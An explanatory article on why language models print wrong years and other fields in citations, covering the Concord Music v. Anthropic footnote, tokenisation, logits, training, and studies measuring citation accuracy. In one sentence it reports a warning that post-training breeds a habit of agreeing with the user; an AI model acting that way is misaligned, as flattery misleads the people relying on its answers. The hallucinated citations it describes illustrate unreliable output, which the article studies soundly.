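# Why language models give wrong dates in citations, and how far the causes have been traced

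## How a language model writes a citation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and students, researchers and lawyers use them to draft reference lists. The references usually look right, but many cite a real publication with the wrong year, author or journal, and nothing in the text marks the error. Specialists call this a hallucination, a term for any false statement a model presents as fact, including references to works that do not exist. They call each part of a citation, such as the author, title or year, a field.

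### A footnote in a copyright case

One such error is unusually well documented because it happened in a court case. Concord Music and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over song lyrics in its training data. In spring 2025, Anthropic filed a statement by one of its data scientists, Olivia Chen. *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reproduces a footnote from the statement, which cited a nonexistent article, "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, in volume 78 of *The American Statistician*, 2024. The footnote's link led to a real article in that journal, on confidence intervals for rare events, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

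Ivana Dukanovic, a lawyer at Anthropic's law firm Latham & Watkins, gave the explanation under oath in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). She said that a colleague found the article with a Google search, and that she then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The volume and page numbers were correct in the filed footnote, as Fortune (2025) reported, but only because Dukanovic's team had corrected them by hand. The team clicked the link and read the article without noticing that its title and authors differed from the footnote's. They also missed that Claude had reworded two other references, changing "Computing Necessary Sample Size" to "Sample Size Estimation" and "Windward Environmental LLC" to "Lower Windward Environmental LLC".

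Dukanovic called it an honest citation mistake. The plaintiffs objected in Concord Music's *Publishers' Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) that this description played down false information Claude had generated. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the paragraph that relied on the citation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Partly Strikes Anthropic Expert's Report, Citing AI Error* (2025).

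Claude got the year right in this case, so it illustrates the type of error but not a wrong date. The mix of correct and incorrect fields still suggests a possible cause. Dukanovic did not say whether Claude had opened the link or worked only from its text, which contains the digits 2024 and the journal's serial number but nothing about the title or authors. If Claude had only that text, the link gave it the year and the journal, and it had to fill in the other fields from somewhere else. This is a guess, and nothing in the court record confirms it or rules it out.

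### Tokens, logits and the next piece of text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, but numbers tend to be split, and the split varies between models. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) found that Llama 3 and the GPT models typically cut strings of digits into threes, OLMo into twos, and Qwen and Gemma into single digits. On that pattern, 2017 would become "201" and "7" in Llama 3, "20" and "17" in OLMo, and four separate digits in Qwen. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found years, such as 2034, split digit by digit.

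Bhatia and colleagues linked heavier splitting of dates into tokens to accuracy losses of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. Their tasks involved comparing dates, adding days to them and finding them in a passage, so the result doesn't prove that splitting causes wrong years in citations.

A model writes one token at a time. It takes in everything so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

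p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose a paper came out in 2018 and the model is about to write the year in a reference to it. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has only three candidates and treats each year as one token. The logits are invented.

| Candidate | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
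| 2016 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 8% |
| 2017 | 3.0 | 20.09 | 57% |
| 2018 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 35% |

If the software always takes the most likely token, it prints 2017 every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it prints 2018 about one time in three, so the year may change when a user asks again. When it prints 2017, the reader can't tell from the citation whether the model gave that year a probability of 57% or 99%.

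The sums are a little more complicated when the year is several tokens long. Llama 3 chooses between these three years when it writes the last digit, after "201". The earlier tokens also matter, because a model that has written "200" can't write 2018 unless it starts the date again, however strongly the rest of its computation favours that year.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A stack of layers produces the logits. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses to study false references, has 64 layers. Each token position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

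A layer adds to the stream in two ways. Attention copies information between positions. When the year comes next, for example, it can bring in information from the title and author tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It is made of neurons, with 27,648 per layer in Qwen2.5-32B and about 1.77 million in all. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple curve to get its activation, a single number. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream, so a neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing.

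After the last layer, the logit of "2017" is the dot product of the final stream with a vector that belongs to the token "2017" (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Because the stream is a sum, the lead of 2017 over 2018 is also a sum, with one term for the starting vector and one for each attention block and each neuron. A rescaling step just before the end complicates the arithmetic, but the lead can still be split up this way. In principle, then, a researcher can work out which parts of the network put the wrong year ahead of the right one.

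A language model's components are not labelled, and none of them stores a table of titles and years. A concept such as "published in the late 2010s" need not sit in any one neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this at the start of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, but they found that neurons describe a model's computation as compactly as features, the specially learned units that many researchers prefer.

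Bhatia and colleagues trained a small classifier on the vectors at each layer of four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. They looked for the first layer at which the classifier could tell whether two differently written dates were the same day, and found that it came earlier in larger models. The network evidently reassembles a date that the tokeniser has split into fragments, and the splitting may matter less for large models than the tokeniser's output suggests.

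### Training, and how researchers test what a part does

The numbers that determine all of this, such as the neurons' vectors and the weights in their sums, are the model's weights. They start out random. In pretraining, the developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and calculate a penalty at every token, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, the penalty is 1.05 if the training text reads "2018", since 2018 had a probability of 0.35. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. The text isn't labelled to show which sentences are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says the model "sees only positive examples of fluent language". Training therefore pushes the model towards a misprinted year in the same way as towards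 a correct one.

The model's bibliographic knowledge is spread through its weights and is called its parametric memory. Without a search tool or a supplied document, this memory is the model's only source.

After pretraining, developers train the model further, typically on people's judgements of its answers, until it follows instructions. This post-training is why a request for ten references gets ten references and not, say, more text in the style of the request. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that it also breeds a habit of agreeing with the user. Post-training seems to add little knowledge about publications. Chen and colleagues compared a Qwen3 model before and after instruction tuning. When they asked for fifteen references at a time, 34.0% of the years were correct before tuning and 33.8% after. When they asked for five,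 the untuned model was a few points ahead. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests looking for the origin of wrong years in pretraining.

To learn what a part of the network contributes, researchers change it and rerun the model, which they call an intervention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it answered Austin, and the researchers found that features for Texas were active. When they replaced those with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The swap showed that the answer depends on the Texas features, while seeing them active would have shown only that they accompany it. In activation patching, another common intervention, researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another.

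A small intervention can change the printed year. In the worked example, adding 1.0 to the logit of 2018 would raise its probability from 35% to 59%, and the model would print 2018 instead.

Interventions can also mislead, because almost any damage makes a model worse. When Chen and colleagues switched off randomly chosen neurons, the share of correct years fell from 48.5% to 40.8%. A researcher who switches off a particular neuron and sees the dates get worse has therefore not shown that the neuron handles dates, unless switching off random neurons has a different effect. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

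### Why the format is easy and the year is hard

Training text contains millions of references, and they all follow one of a few patterns, such as surname, initials, year in brackets, title, and journal in italics. Each reference trains the model on the same small set of rules, so a model that has seen a thousand references from chemistry can format one from medieval history.

The publication date of one paper has almost no bearing on the date of another, so the model has to learn each one separately from texts that cite the paper. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) distinguish learnable patterns such as grammar and spelling, where pretrained models make few errors, from one-off facts such as birthdays, where errors are unavoidable. OpenAI illustrates the difference with pet photos. With enough labelled examples,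 a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

A paper's topic, vocabulary and authors' careers all narrow the range of likely publication years, and if its journal issues one volume a year, the volume number determines the year. A model can therefore produce a plausible year for a paper that rarely appeared in its training data. If that year is wrong, the error is harder to spot than an implausible date, such as 1911 for a paper on neural networks.

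Chen and colleagues asked models for references in a fixed machine-readable layout with a slot for each field, and checked the contents against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. In one sample from Qwen2.5-32B, every output had a valid layout, but fewer than half of the years were correct. Switching off random neurons lowered the share of valid layouts to 97%, which suggests that the model was producing the layout itself rather than having software force it. The same change had a much larger effect on titles, cutting the share that were correct from 76.3% to 59.9%. Across eight citation styles, from APA to Vancouver, the error rate for any field varied by less than four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

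### Three meanings of "confident"

People often describe such errors as "confidently wrong", and the phrase runs together things that can come apart.

In the technical sense, a model is confident when it gives its answer a high token probability. When a year spans several tokens, the result depends on how their probabilities are combined. Suppose the digits 2, 0, 1 and 7 get probabilities of 0.98, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.57. The probability of the whole year is their product, about 0.50. Many researchers instead report the geometric mean, here the fourth root of that product, so that long answers are not penalised. That gives 0.84, well above the last digit's 0.57, because the first three digits are easy to predict. If the model wrote the year as two tokens, "20" and "17", the same product of 0.50 would give a geometric mean of 0.71.

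The surrounding text matters even more than the arithmetic. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the geometric mean for answers that five open models had given to general-knowledge and exam questions, placing the same answers after different prompts. It averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A claim that a model was "90% sure" of a year therefore means little unless the prompt is also given.

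People usually call a statement confident because of its wording. Someone who is unsure says "probably" or "I think", and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of how much certainty such phrases convey. A reference has no natural place for them. Bibliographies don't list "Smith, J. (probably 2017)", so a model that follows the conventions prints a doubtful year the same way as a certain one. The footnote in the Concord case named its authors without any sign of doubt mainly because footnotes are always written that way.

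The remaining sense is the score a model states when a user asks how sure it is, such as "9 out of 10". In tests, this score was only weakly related to the token probability. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 models on eight tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. They calculated the probabilities with a softmax over the candidates, as in the example with three years. Item by item, the average correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Instruction-tuned models often reported higher scores than untuned ones, and their scores matched their accuracy less well.

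In Kim and Kang's tests, a correct answer got a higher stated score than a wrong one about 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But when the researchers supplied an answer and asked the model only to rate it, the scores barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. A year close to the right one is a plausible wrong answer, though neither team tested citations.

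## Establishing that the date is wrong

Many papers appear in more than one version, so a year that looks wrong may belong to another version. A date is wrong only if it matches none of the versions a reader could cite. To establish that, a checker has to identify the work, list its versions, compare the reference with each one field by field, and find out whether the model searched the web or answered from what it learned in training.

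### Identifying the work

A reference usually gives both the work's title and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for each publication. In references from a language model, the two sometimes don't lead to the same paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a reference missing from a biomedical passage. One model gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the DOI of an orthodontics paper. A checker who followed only the DOI would conclude that every field was wrong, so it is safer to look up the title and the DOI separately.

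The year is also more likely to be wrong when the title and identifier do not match. When the title was real, the year was correct in 95.8% of references if an identifier led to the same paper and in 65.0% if none did.

The checker should also work from the reference as printed. *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of reference lists in computing education, found apparent author errors that existed only in text extracted from the publisher's data files, while the PDFs listed the authors correctly.

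### One paper, two correct years

In December 2015, Kaiming He and three colleagues posted "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", which became one of the most cited papers in AI, on the preprint server arXiv. They presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2016. A model asked to cite it could give any of these combinations:

| Venue and year given | What they match | Verdict |
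|---|---|---|
| arXiv, 2015 | The preprint | Correct |
| CVPR, 2016 | The conference paper | Correct |
| CVPR, 2015 | The venue of one version and the year of the other | Mixed versions |
| CVPR, 2017 | Neither version | Wrong date |

In the mixed reference, 2015 is a correct year for the paper. But the 2015 conference took place six months before the preprint appeared, so the paper is not in its proceedings. Checking the year alone would miss this error, which comes from pairing that year with the conference.

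The same ambiguity can arise within a single journal version. An article may go online in December and appear in a printed issue the following February, and the publisher's record may hold both dates.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, listed the versions of 997 papers, starting from OpenAlex, which records where each paper is hosted. They counted preprints, conference papers and journal articles as versions, but not copies of them, such as those in repositories. They found more than one citable version for 13.4% of the papers, ranging from 0.4% in medicine to 44.8% in quantum computing.

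For AI the figure was 2.0%, because OpenAlex listed an arXiv version for only 5 of 247 papers. That is almost certainly far too few, since most machine-learning researchers post preprints. Rao and Callison-Burch tried not to penalise a model for citing a different version, yet their examples of wrong venues include an arXiv reference to a paper that appeared at the conference ICML. If the record for He's paper lacked the preprint, the same procedure would mark the correct date of 2015 as an error.

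Researchers also disagree about how to classify such cases. *HALLMARK* (2026), a collection of 2,526 references for testing citation checkers, counts a preprint cited as a published paper as a hallucination. In its tests, the ranking of the checkers depended on the definition of hallucination, for instance on whether it included a real work cited with the wrong venue. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) put 188 references in a separate class because their differences from the publisher's record were acceptable.

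### Whether the model searched

A wrong year that the model copied from a web page needs a different explanation from one that came from its weights. AI companies' APIs return a partial record of the model's web searches. OpenAI's API returns GPT-5's search queries and the URLs of the pages it found, while Anthropic's returns the URLs for Claude but not the queries. If the record contains no search and the prompt contained no date, the year came from the model's weights.

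A log that does contain searches is much weaker evidence of where a field came from. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a model transcribed a field from a retrieved page or rebuilt it from memory after searching. In their discussion, they nevertheless call it common for a model to find the right paper and then reconstruct the reference from memory. That may well happen, but they can't establish it from their logs.

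A checker can rerun the request with search switched off, preferably several times, to see which year the model gives from its weights alone. If the same wrong year comes back, the error more likely came from memory, though a web page may contain the same mistake.

### A test with 931 papers

Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often models with web search get each field of a reference right. They asked for references in BibTeX, a plain-text format with a labelled slot for each field. The prompt gave the paper's title and first author, plus the second author if there were only two, but left out the year, venue and DOI. They sent GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash one request each per paper and got 2,793 references in total.

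The 931 papers came from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and fell into three tiers. The 393 popular papers were the most cited in their fields from 2010 to 2022. The 347 little-cited papers, from 2015 to 2025, were in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference. The 191 recent papers were from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. Rao and Callison-Burch dropped 66 of the original 997 papers, mostly errata, editorials and similar items. They dropped some of the 66 because databases disagreed about the year, so the benchmark leaves out some of the papers that are hardest to date.

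They gave each of nine fields one of six labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the record of any citable version |
| Missing | The model left out a field that the record contains |
| Partially correct | Overlaps with the record, such as a shortened author list |
| Substituted | Comes from a different paper or the wrong version |
| Fabricated | Has no verifiable source |
| Not applicable | The record has no such field, such as a volume number for a preprint |

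Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the applicable fields. The rule for years required all four digits to match. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified the other 1,472 fields as partially correct, substituted or fabricated. When a person relabelled a sample of 521 such fields from the whole project, the person's and the model's labels agreed on 80.4% of them, including all 56 years.

Of the applicable fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of references had every field correct. References averaged about 8.3 applicable fields, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of references would have had none. Errors evidently cluster in some references. The 50.9% also overstates accuracy, because the test compared only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every author's surname to match, accuracy on the author field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

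The year was correct in 88.3% of references overall, with Gemini at 94.4%, GPT-5 at 87.4% and Claude at 83.1%. The differences between tiers were larger:

| Papers | Year correct | References without a correct year |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 98.7% | About 15 of 1,179 |
| Little-cited | 88.3% | About 120 of 1,041 |
| Recent | 67.0% | About 190 of 573 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages, is an upper limit on wrong dates because it includes references with no year. In 23 cases, a model that had not searched returned no usable reference, and every field counted as missing.

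Rao and Callison-Burch read the drop from popular to recent papers as a sign that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. That is reasonable, but search would produce a drop too, because many more web pages give the dates of famous papers. One of their own checks supports this explanation. GPT-5's accuracy across all fields was 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so memory can't explain the difference. They attribute it to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers.

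GPT-5 wrote 49 references without searching, 48 of them to popular papers, and got 85.1% of their fields right. This is the clearest evidence that a model can supply most of a popular paper's reference from memory, though the sample is small and includes only papers for which GPT-5 skipped the search.

### A whole record replaced, or one field wrong

A wrong year may come with other details from another paper's record, or it may be the only error in the citation. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of each pattern, though neither example contains a wrong year.

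For a little-cited 2016 item in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* about where cancer returns after kidney surgery, GPT-5 returned a different, real article from the *International Journal of Urology* on the same disease, with the same first author. The title, journal and DOI were those of the urology article, and the volume and pages fitted its journal. The year counted as correct only because both papers came out in 2016.

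In the other example, Gemini correctly identified a well-known 2012 conference paper by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, with the right authors, venue and year, but it gave the pages as 539–547, while the record has 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long, but Gemini's starts nine pages too early. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had learned the paper's length but not its starting page, though this is a guess.

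Of the 1,372 references with at least one fault, 895 had one or two faulty fields. Only 14 had three or more fields labelled as substituted, which was the researchers' test for a replaced record, and 11 of those were in medicine and little-cited papers. The remaining 463 had three or more faults of various kinds.

However, the year was rarely wrong on its own. When it was wrong, the venue was also wrong in 87% of cases and the DOI in 91%. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the model had retrieved the wrong paper. That is hard to accept as the main cause, since they counted only 14 replaced records and more than 300 references without a correct year.

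Two other explanations fit the numbers. A model that finds little about a paper may leave out the year, venue and DOI together, and the study counts omitted fields as faults. The model may also have cited a preprint missing from the list of versions, in which case the reference can fail on all three fields even though the model has the right paper. Preprints also caused labelling errors. In the human check, the person and the labelling model disagreed on 29 of the 76 DOIs in the sample, mostly because the labelling model had taken a preprint's DOI for that of another paper.

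Even for a single wrong date, comparing the fields narrows down the possible causes. If the venue, volume and DOI all belong to the right paper, the model had identified that paper, and only the year needs explaining. If they belong to another paper, the year probably came from that paper too.

### Why a bare year can't be traced

None of the wrong years in the study received the label "substituted", but this follows from the way the labels work, so it doesn't show whether models take years from other papers.

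The language model that assigned the labels answered two questions about each mismatched value. The first was whether the value overlapped meaningfully with the record. The instructions gave a year off by one because of publication delays as an example, so 2017 for a 2016 paper would be partially correct. The second was whether the value clearly came from a different paper, and the model was instructed to answer no when in doubt. A year can't identify a specific paper the way a title or DOI can, because millions of works share it. Even the 393 popular papers in the benchmark span only 13 years, so on average about 30 of them share each one. If a 2016 paper is cited as 2019, the labeling model therefore can't tell whether the year came from another paper, and it labels the year "fabricated".

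The kidney-surgery example shows that the label "fabricated" reveals little about where a value came from. GPT-5 gave volume 23, issue 5, pages 378–384, and all three were labelled "fabricated", although Rao and Callison-Burch themselves note that they fit the journal of the article GPT-5 had returned. If that article had come out in 2014, its year would presumably have been labelled "fabricated" too.

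A wrong year on an otherwise correct reference may come from another paper by the same authors, a misprint in the training data, or a guess based on the paper's topic. Finding a source that matches the wrong year doesn't prove that the error came from there, since an author who publishes every year has a paper from any year the model might give. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs evidence from outside the reference, such as search logs, the training data or the model's internal values.

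### Studies that count something else

Most large studies of false references test whether the cited work exists, so we can learn little about wrong dates from their rates. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and called a reference valid if they found a title at least 90% similar, so a real paper cited with the wrong year counts as valid.

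Of the 331,809 references extracted, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The average also varied by subject, from 28.8% in language processing to 80.2% in digital libraries. Combining web search with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect.

The rate rose steadily with the publication year, from 27.61% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. These are the years the models printed, and an invented paper has no true year to compare with the printed one. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data can't have contained many papers from 2025. The trend mostly shows that a recent date on a reference from these models is a reason to doubt that the paper exists.

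Xu and colleagues also tested whether the 13 models could check references. Each judged 100, half of them valid, with web search enabled. They were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were from 2025, but the result is a good reason to check a date in a database rather than ask another chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million manuscripts in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They searched for the titles in two large indexes, removed non-academic sources, and tried Google Scholar for the rest.

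Some titles had always failed to match, because of formatting problems or gaps in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over the failure rate from before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in these four collections for 2025. The method can't identify which references are hallucinated, and a real title with a wrong date counts as a match.

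| Study | References examined | What counts as an error | Rate | A real paper with a wrong year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Written by three models with web search | Any of nine fields wrong or missing | 49.1% of references | Counts |
| Xu and colleagues | Lists written by 13 models | Title not found | 14.2% to 94.9%, by model | Passes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Printed in preprints and journal articles | Titles not found, above the earlier baseline | 0.21% to 1.91%, by collection | Passes |

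These rates can't be ranked or averaged because Xu and colleagues studied unedited model output, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied papers whose authors had already chosen, corrected or discarded suggestions, and in which people had found many of the references themselves. The 49.1% also includes references whose only fault is a missing issue number.

Even two audits of published papers can differ widely. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), from a Polish technology site, reports an audit that Topaz also led. His team compared cited titles with DOI records for 21.6 million references and found 1,135 suspicious ones, about 0.005%. That is a fortieth of the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues found. Topaz's audit covered different collections and began in January 2023, before the steepest rise. It also only examined references with a DOI, so it would have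 missed invented papers without one.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which tested chatbots on finding the studies in 20 medical reviews, counts a wrong year as an error. Of the 7,676 citations that matched a study, 232 (3.0%) had errors in details such as the lead author, year, journal or page range. This rate excludes citations that matched none of the studies, and it doesn't separate wrong years from the other errors.

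### Models released in 2026

Some recent models invent far fewer papers than GPT-3.5 did. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did.

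Topaz and colleagues got much worse results from models only a few months older. Of their 26 models, the five first released between January and May 2026 invented the paper in 35.3% of responses and got every field right in 31.8%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model writing a literature review can cite whatever it knows best, while Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular passage. For 50 of their 69 passages, the original printed reference was fabricated, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

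Refusals complicate the comparison further. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it supplied.

Although language models have improved, published papers with suspicious references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the audit that Spider's Web describes. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports Topaz's view that the rise is probably due to more people using language models, including older ones.

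A fall in invented papers doesn't imply a similar fall in wrong dates. In Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, 18% of the works GPT-4 cited were invented, against 55% for GPT-3.5. Among the real works, as Rao and Callison-Burch recount, the date was wrong in 16% of GPT-4's citations and 22% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's invention rate was therefore about two thirds lower than GPT-3.5's, but its rate of wrong dates was only about a quarter lower.

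## Looking for the date in the training data

A reference alone doesn't show whether the model guessed a wrong year or learned it from a misprint, but the training data could. If the model guessed, the data probably gave the correct year rarely or never. If it copied a misprint, the misprint must appear in the data. But outsiders can't see the data behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so most of the evidence is about how often facts of this type appear in training text and what models do with rare ones.

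### Why rare facts lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to some errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof uses the model to classify proposed answers to questions as right or wrong. Half of the proposed answers are right, and the other half are wrong ones picked at random. An answer is classified as right if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers to the question, and as wrong otherwise.

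Each mistake by the judge implies errors when the model writes. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If the judge rejects right answers, the model gives them very little probability. But pretraining pushes the model to put about as much total probability on its low-rated answers as the training data do, so whatever the right answers don't get goes to wrong ones. Adding this up gives a minimum error rate:

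error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test the judge gets wrong) − 2/E − δ

The 2 in 2/E is the number of valid responses to each question, which are the right answer and "I don't know". The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers the judge accepts and their total probability in the data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

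Birthdays are the standard example. Suppose 20% of the questions are about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. For these people, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Right answers make up half the test, and the judge rejects 20% of them, so it gets 10% of the whole test wrong. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 20% minus 2/364, or 19.5%, if δ is zero. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because one in 365 of its guesses at the unseen birthdays is right by chance.

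Nobody can list the birthdays that a corpus leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many there are from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, then about 20% of any further statements would concern people the corpus doesn't cover. Kalai and colleagues use this share, s, in their result for arbitrary facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

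error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements in the training data. The term containing N allows for chance, and it subtracts 11.8 percentage points with a million statements but only 1.5 points with 100 million.

The share s is a fraction of statements, which can be very different from the fraction of people or papers. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of publication dates, of which 20 million are each the only one for their paper and the other 80 million concern 4 million well-known papers. Then s is 20%, although 83% of the papers appear only once. The formula also assumes that users ask about papers in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Someone who mostly asks about obscure papers should expect a much higher error rate.

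*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in small simulations and found that the rate of false statements rose in a nearly straight line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved the rate in some cases. It also made the model less well calibrated, as the formula predicts, because the error rate can fall below the minimum only if δ grows.

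### Years are easier to guess than birthdays

The theorem assumes that every plausible answer is equally likely and that the answer to one question has no bearing on the answer to another. Publication years don't fit these assumptions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example of an arbitrary fact, but anyone who knows Stephen King's other novels could place it within a few years. Someone familiar with a paper's topic, authors and journal could do the same for the paper.

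As the list of plausible years gets shorter, the bound weakens much faster than the errors decrease. The table keeps the 20% share from the birthday example, sets δ to zero and assumes a very large corpus. The last column assumes that the model has learned every fact it saw and guesses evenly among the plausible answers for the rest.

| Plausible answers | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Error rate of a model that guesses evenly |
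|---|---|---|
| 365 (birthdays) | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| 30 (years) | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| 10 (years) | None | 18.0% |

With ten plausible years, 2/E is 22%, which is more than the 20%, so the theorem does not rule out a model with no errors. A model that guesses would still be wrong 18% of the time.

In practice, some years are more likely than others. Suppose a paper's topic implies a 40% chance that it was published in 2017, 20% each for 2016 and 2018, and 10% each for 2015 and 2019. A model that always picks the most likely year is right 40% of the time, and one that draws at random in these proportions is right 26% of the time. A correct year is therefore weak evidence that the training data contained the paper's date.

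Uzunoglu and colleagues change the theory in a way that suits years better. They distinguish a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each statement on the frontier has a one in four chance of being true, the model produces one true statement for every three false ones. To study scientific discovery, they trained models on materials science and genomics data in which they controlled the share of facts seen once. A higher share led to more correct predictions about materials and DNA sequences that the models had not seen. Facts that appear once push a model to go beyond its data, which produces both right and wrong guesses, and a correctly guessed year is in this sense a small discovery.

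*Innovation* (2026) proves a related result for corpora of any size: a model that gives some probability to unseen statements must produce false ones at a comparable rate. The proof no longer assumes that all unseen statements are equally common, but it still assumes that they are equally likely to be true. That second assumption fails for publication years.

Kalai and colleagues themselves doubt that rarity explains false references. Authors publicise their work, so a paper tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, on a publication server and in other papers' reference lists. Few papers should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models often get references wrong. The researchers suggest that the cause may be how a neural network stores such records, since a network is less reliable than a database built from the same text.

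### Counting mentions through citations

One way to check that reasoning is to count how often papers appear in public training text. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, collected 1.92 million papers published up to 2019. The median paper had seven citations, and 44% had four or fewer. For a sample of 6,048 papers, they searched two corpora for the title together with the first author's name. The first has 6.1 trillion tokens and is for the open model OLMo 2, and the second has 1.4 trillion and imitates the data behind Meta's LLaMA.

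The average number of matches was close to zero for papers with up to four citations and consistently higher for those with more than 128. A large part of the literature may therefore hardly appear in the training data. The search misses mentions with different capitalisation or punctuation, so the true counts are higher.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that citation counts measure frequency better than text matches or web searches do. Google reported 49.3 million results for a paper with no citations because its title, "Is this tragic or comic", is an ordinary phrase. Citation counts are also useful for studying dates because nearly every reference to a paper includes a year.

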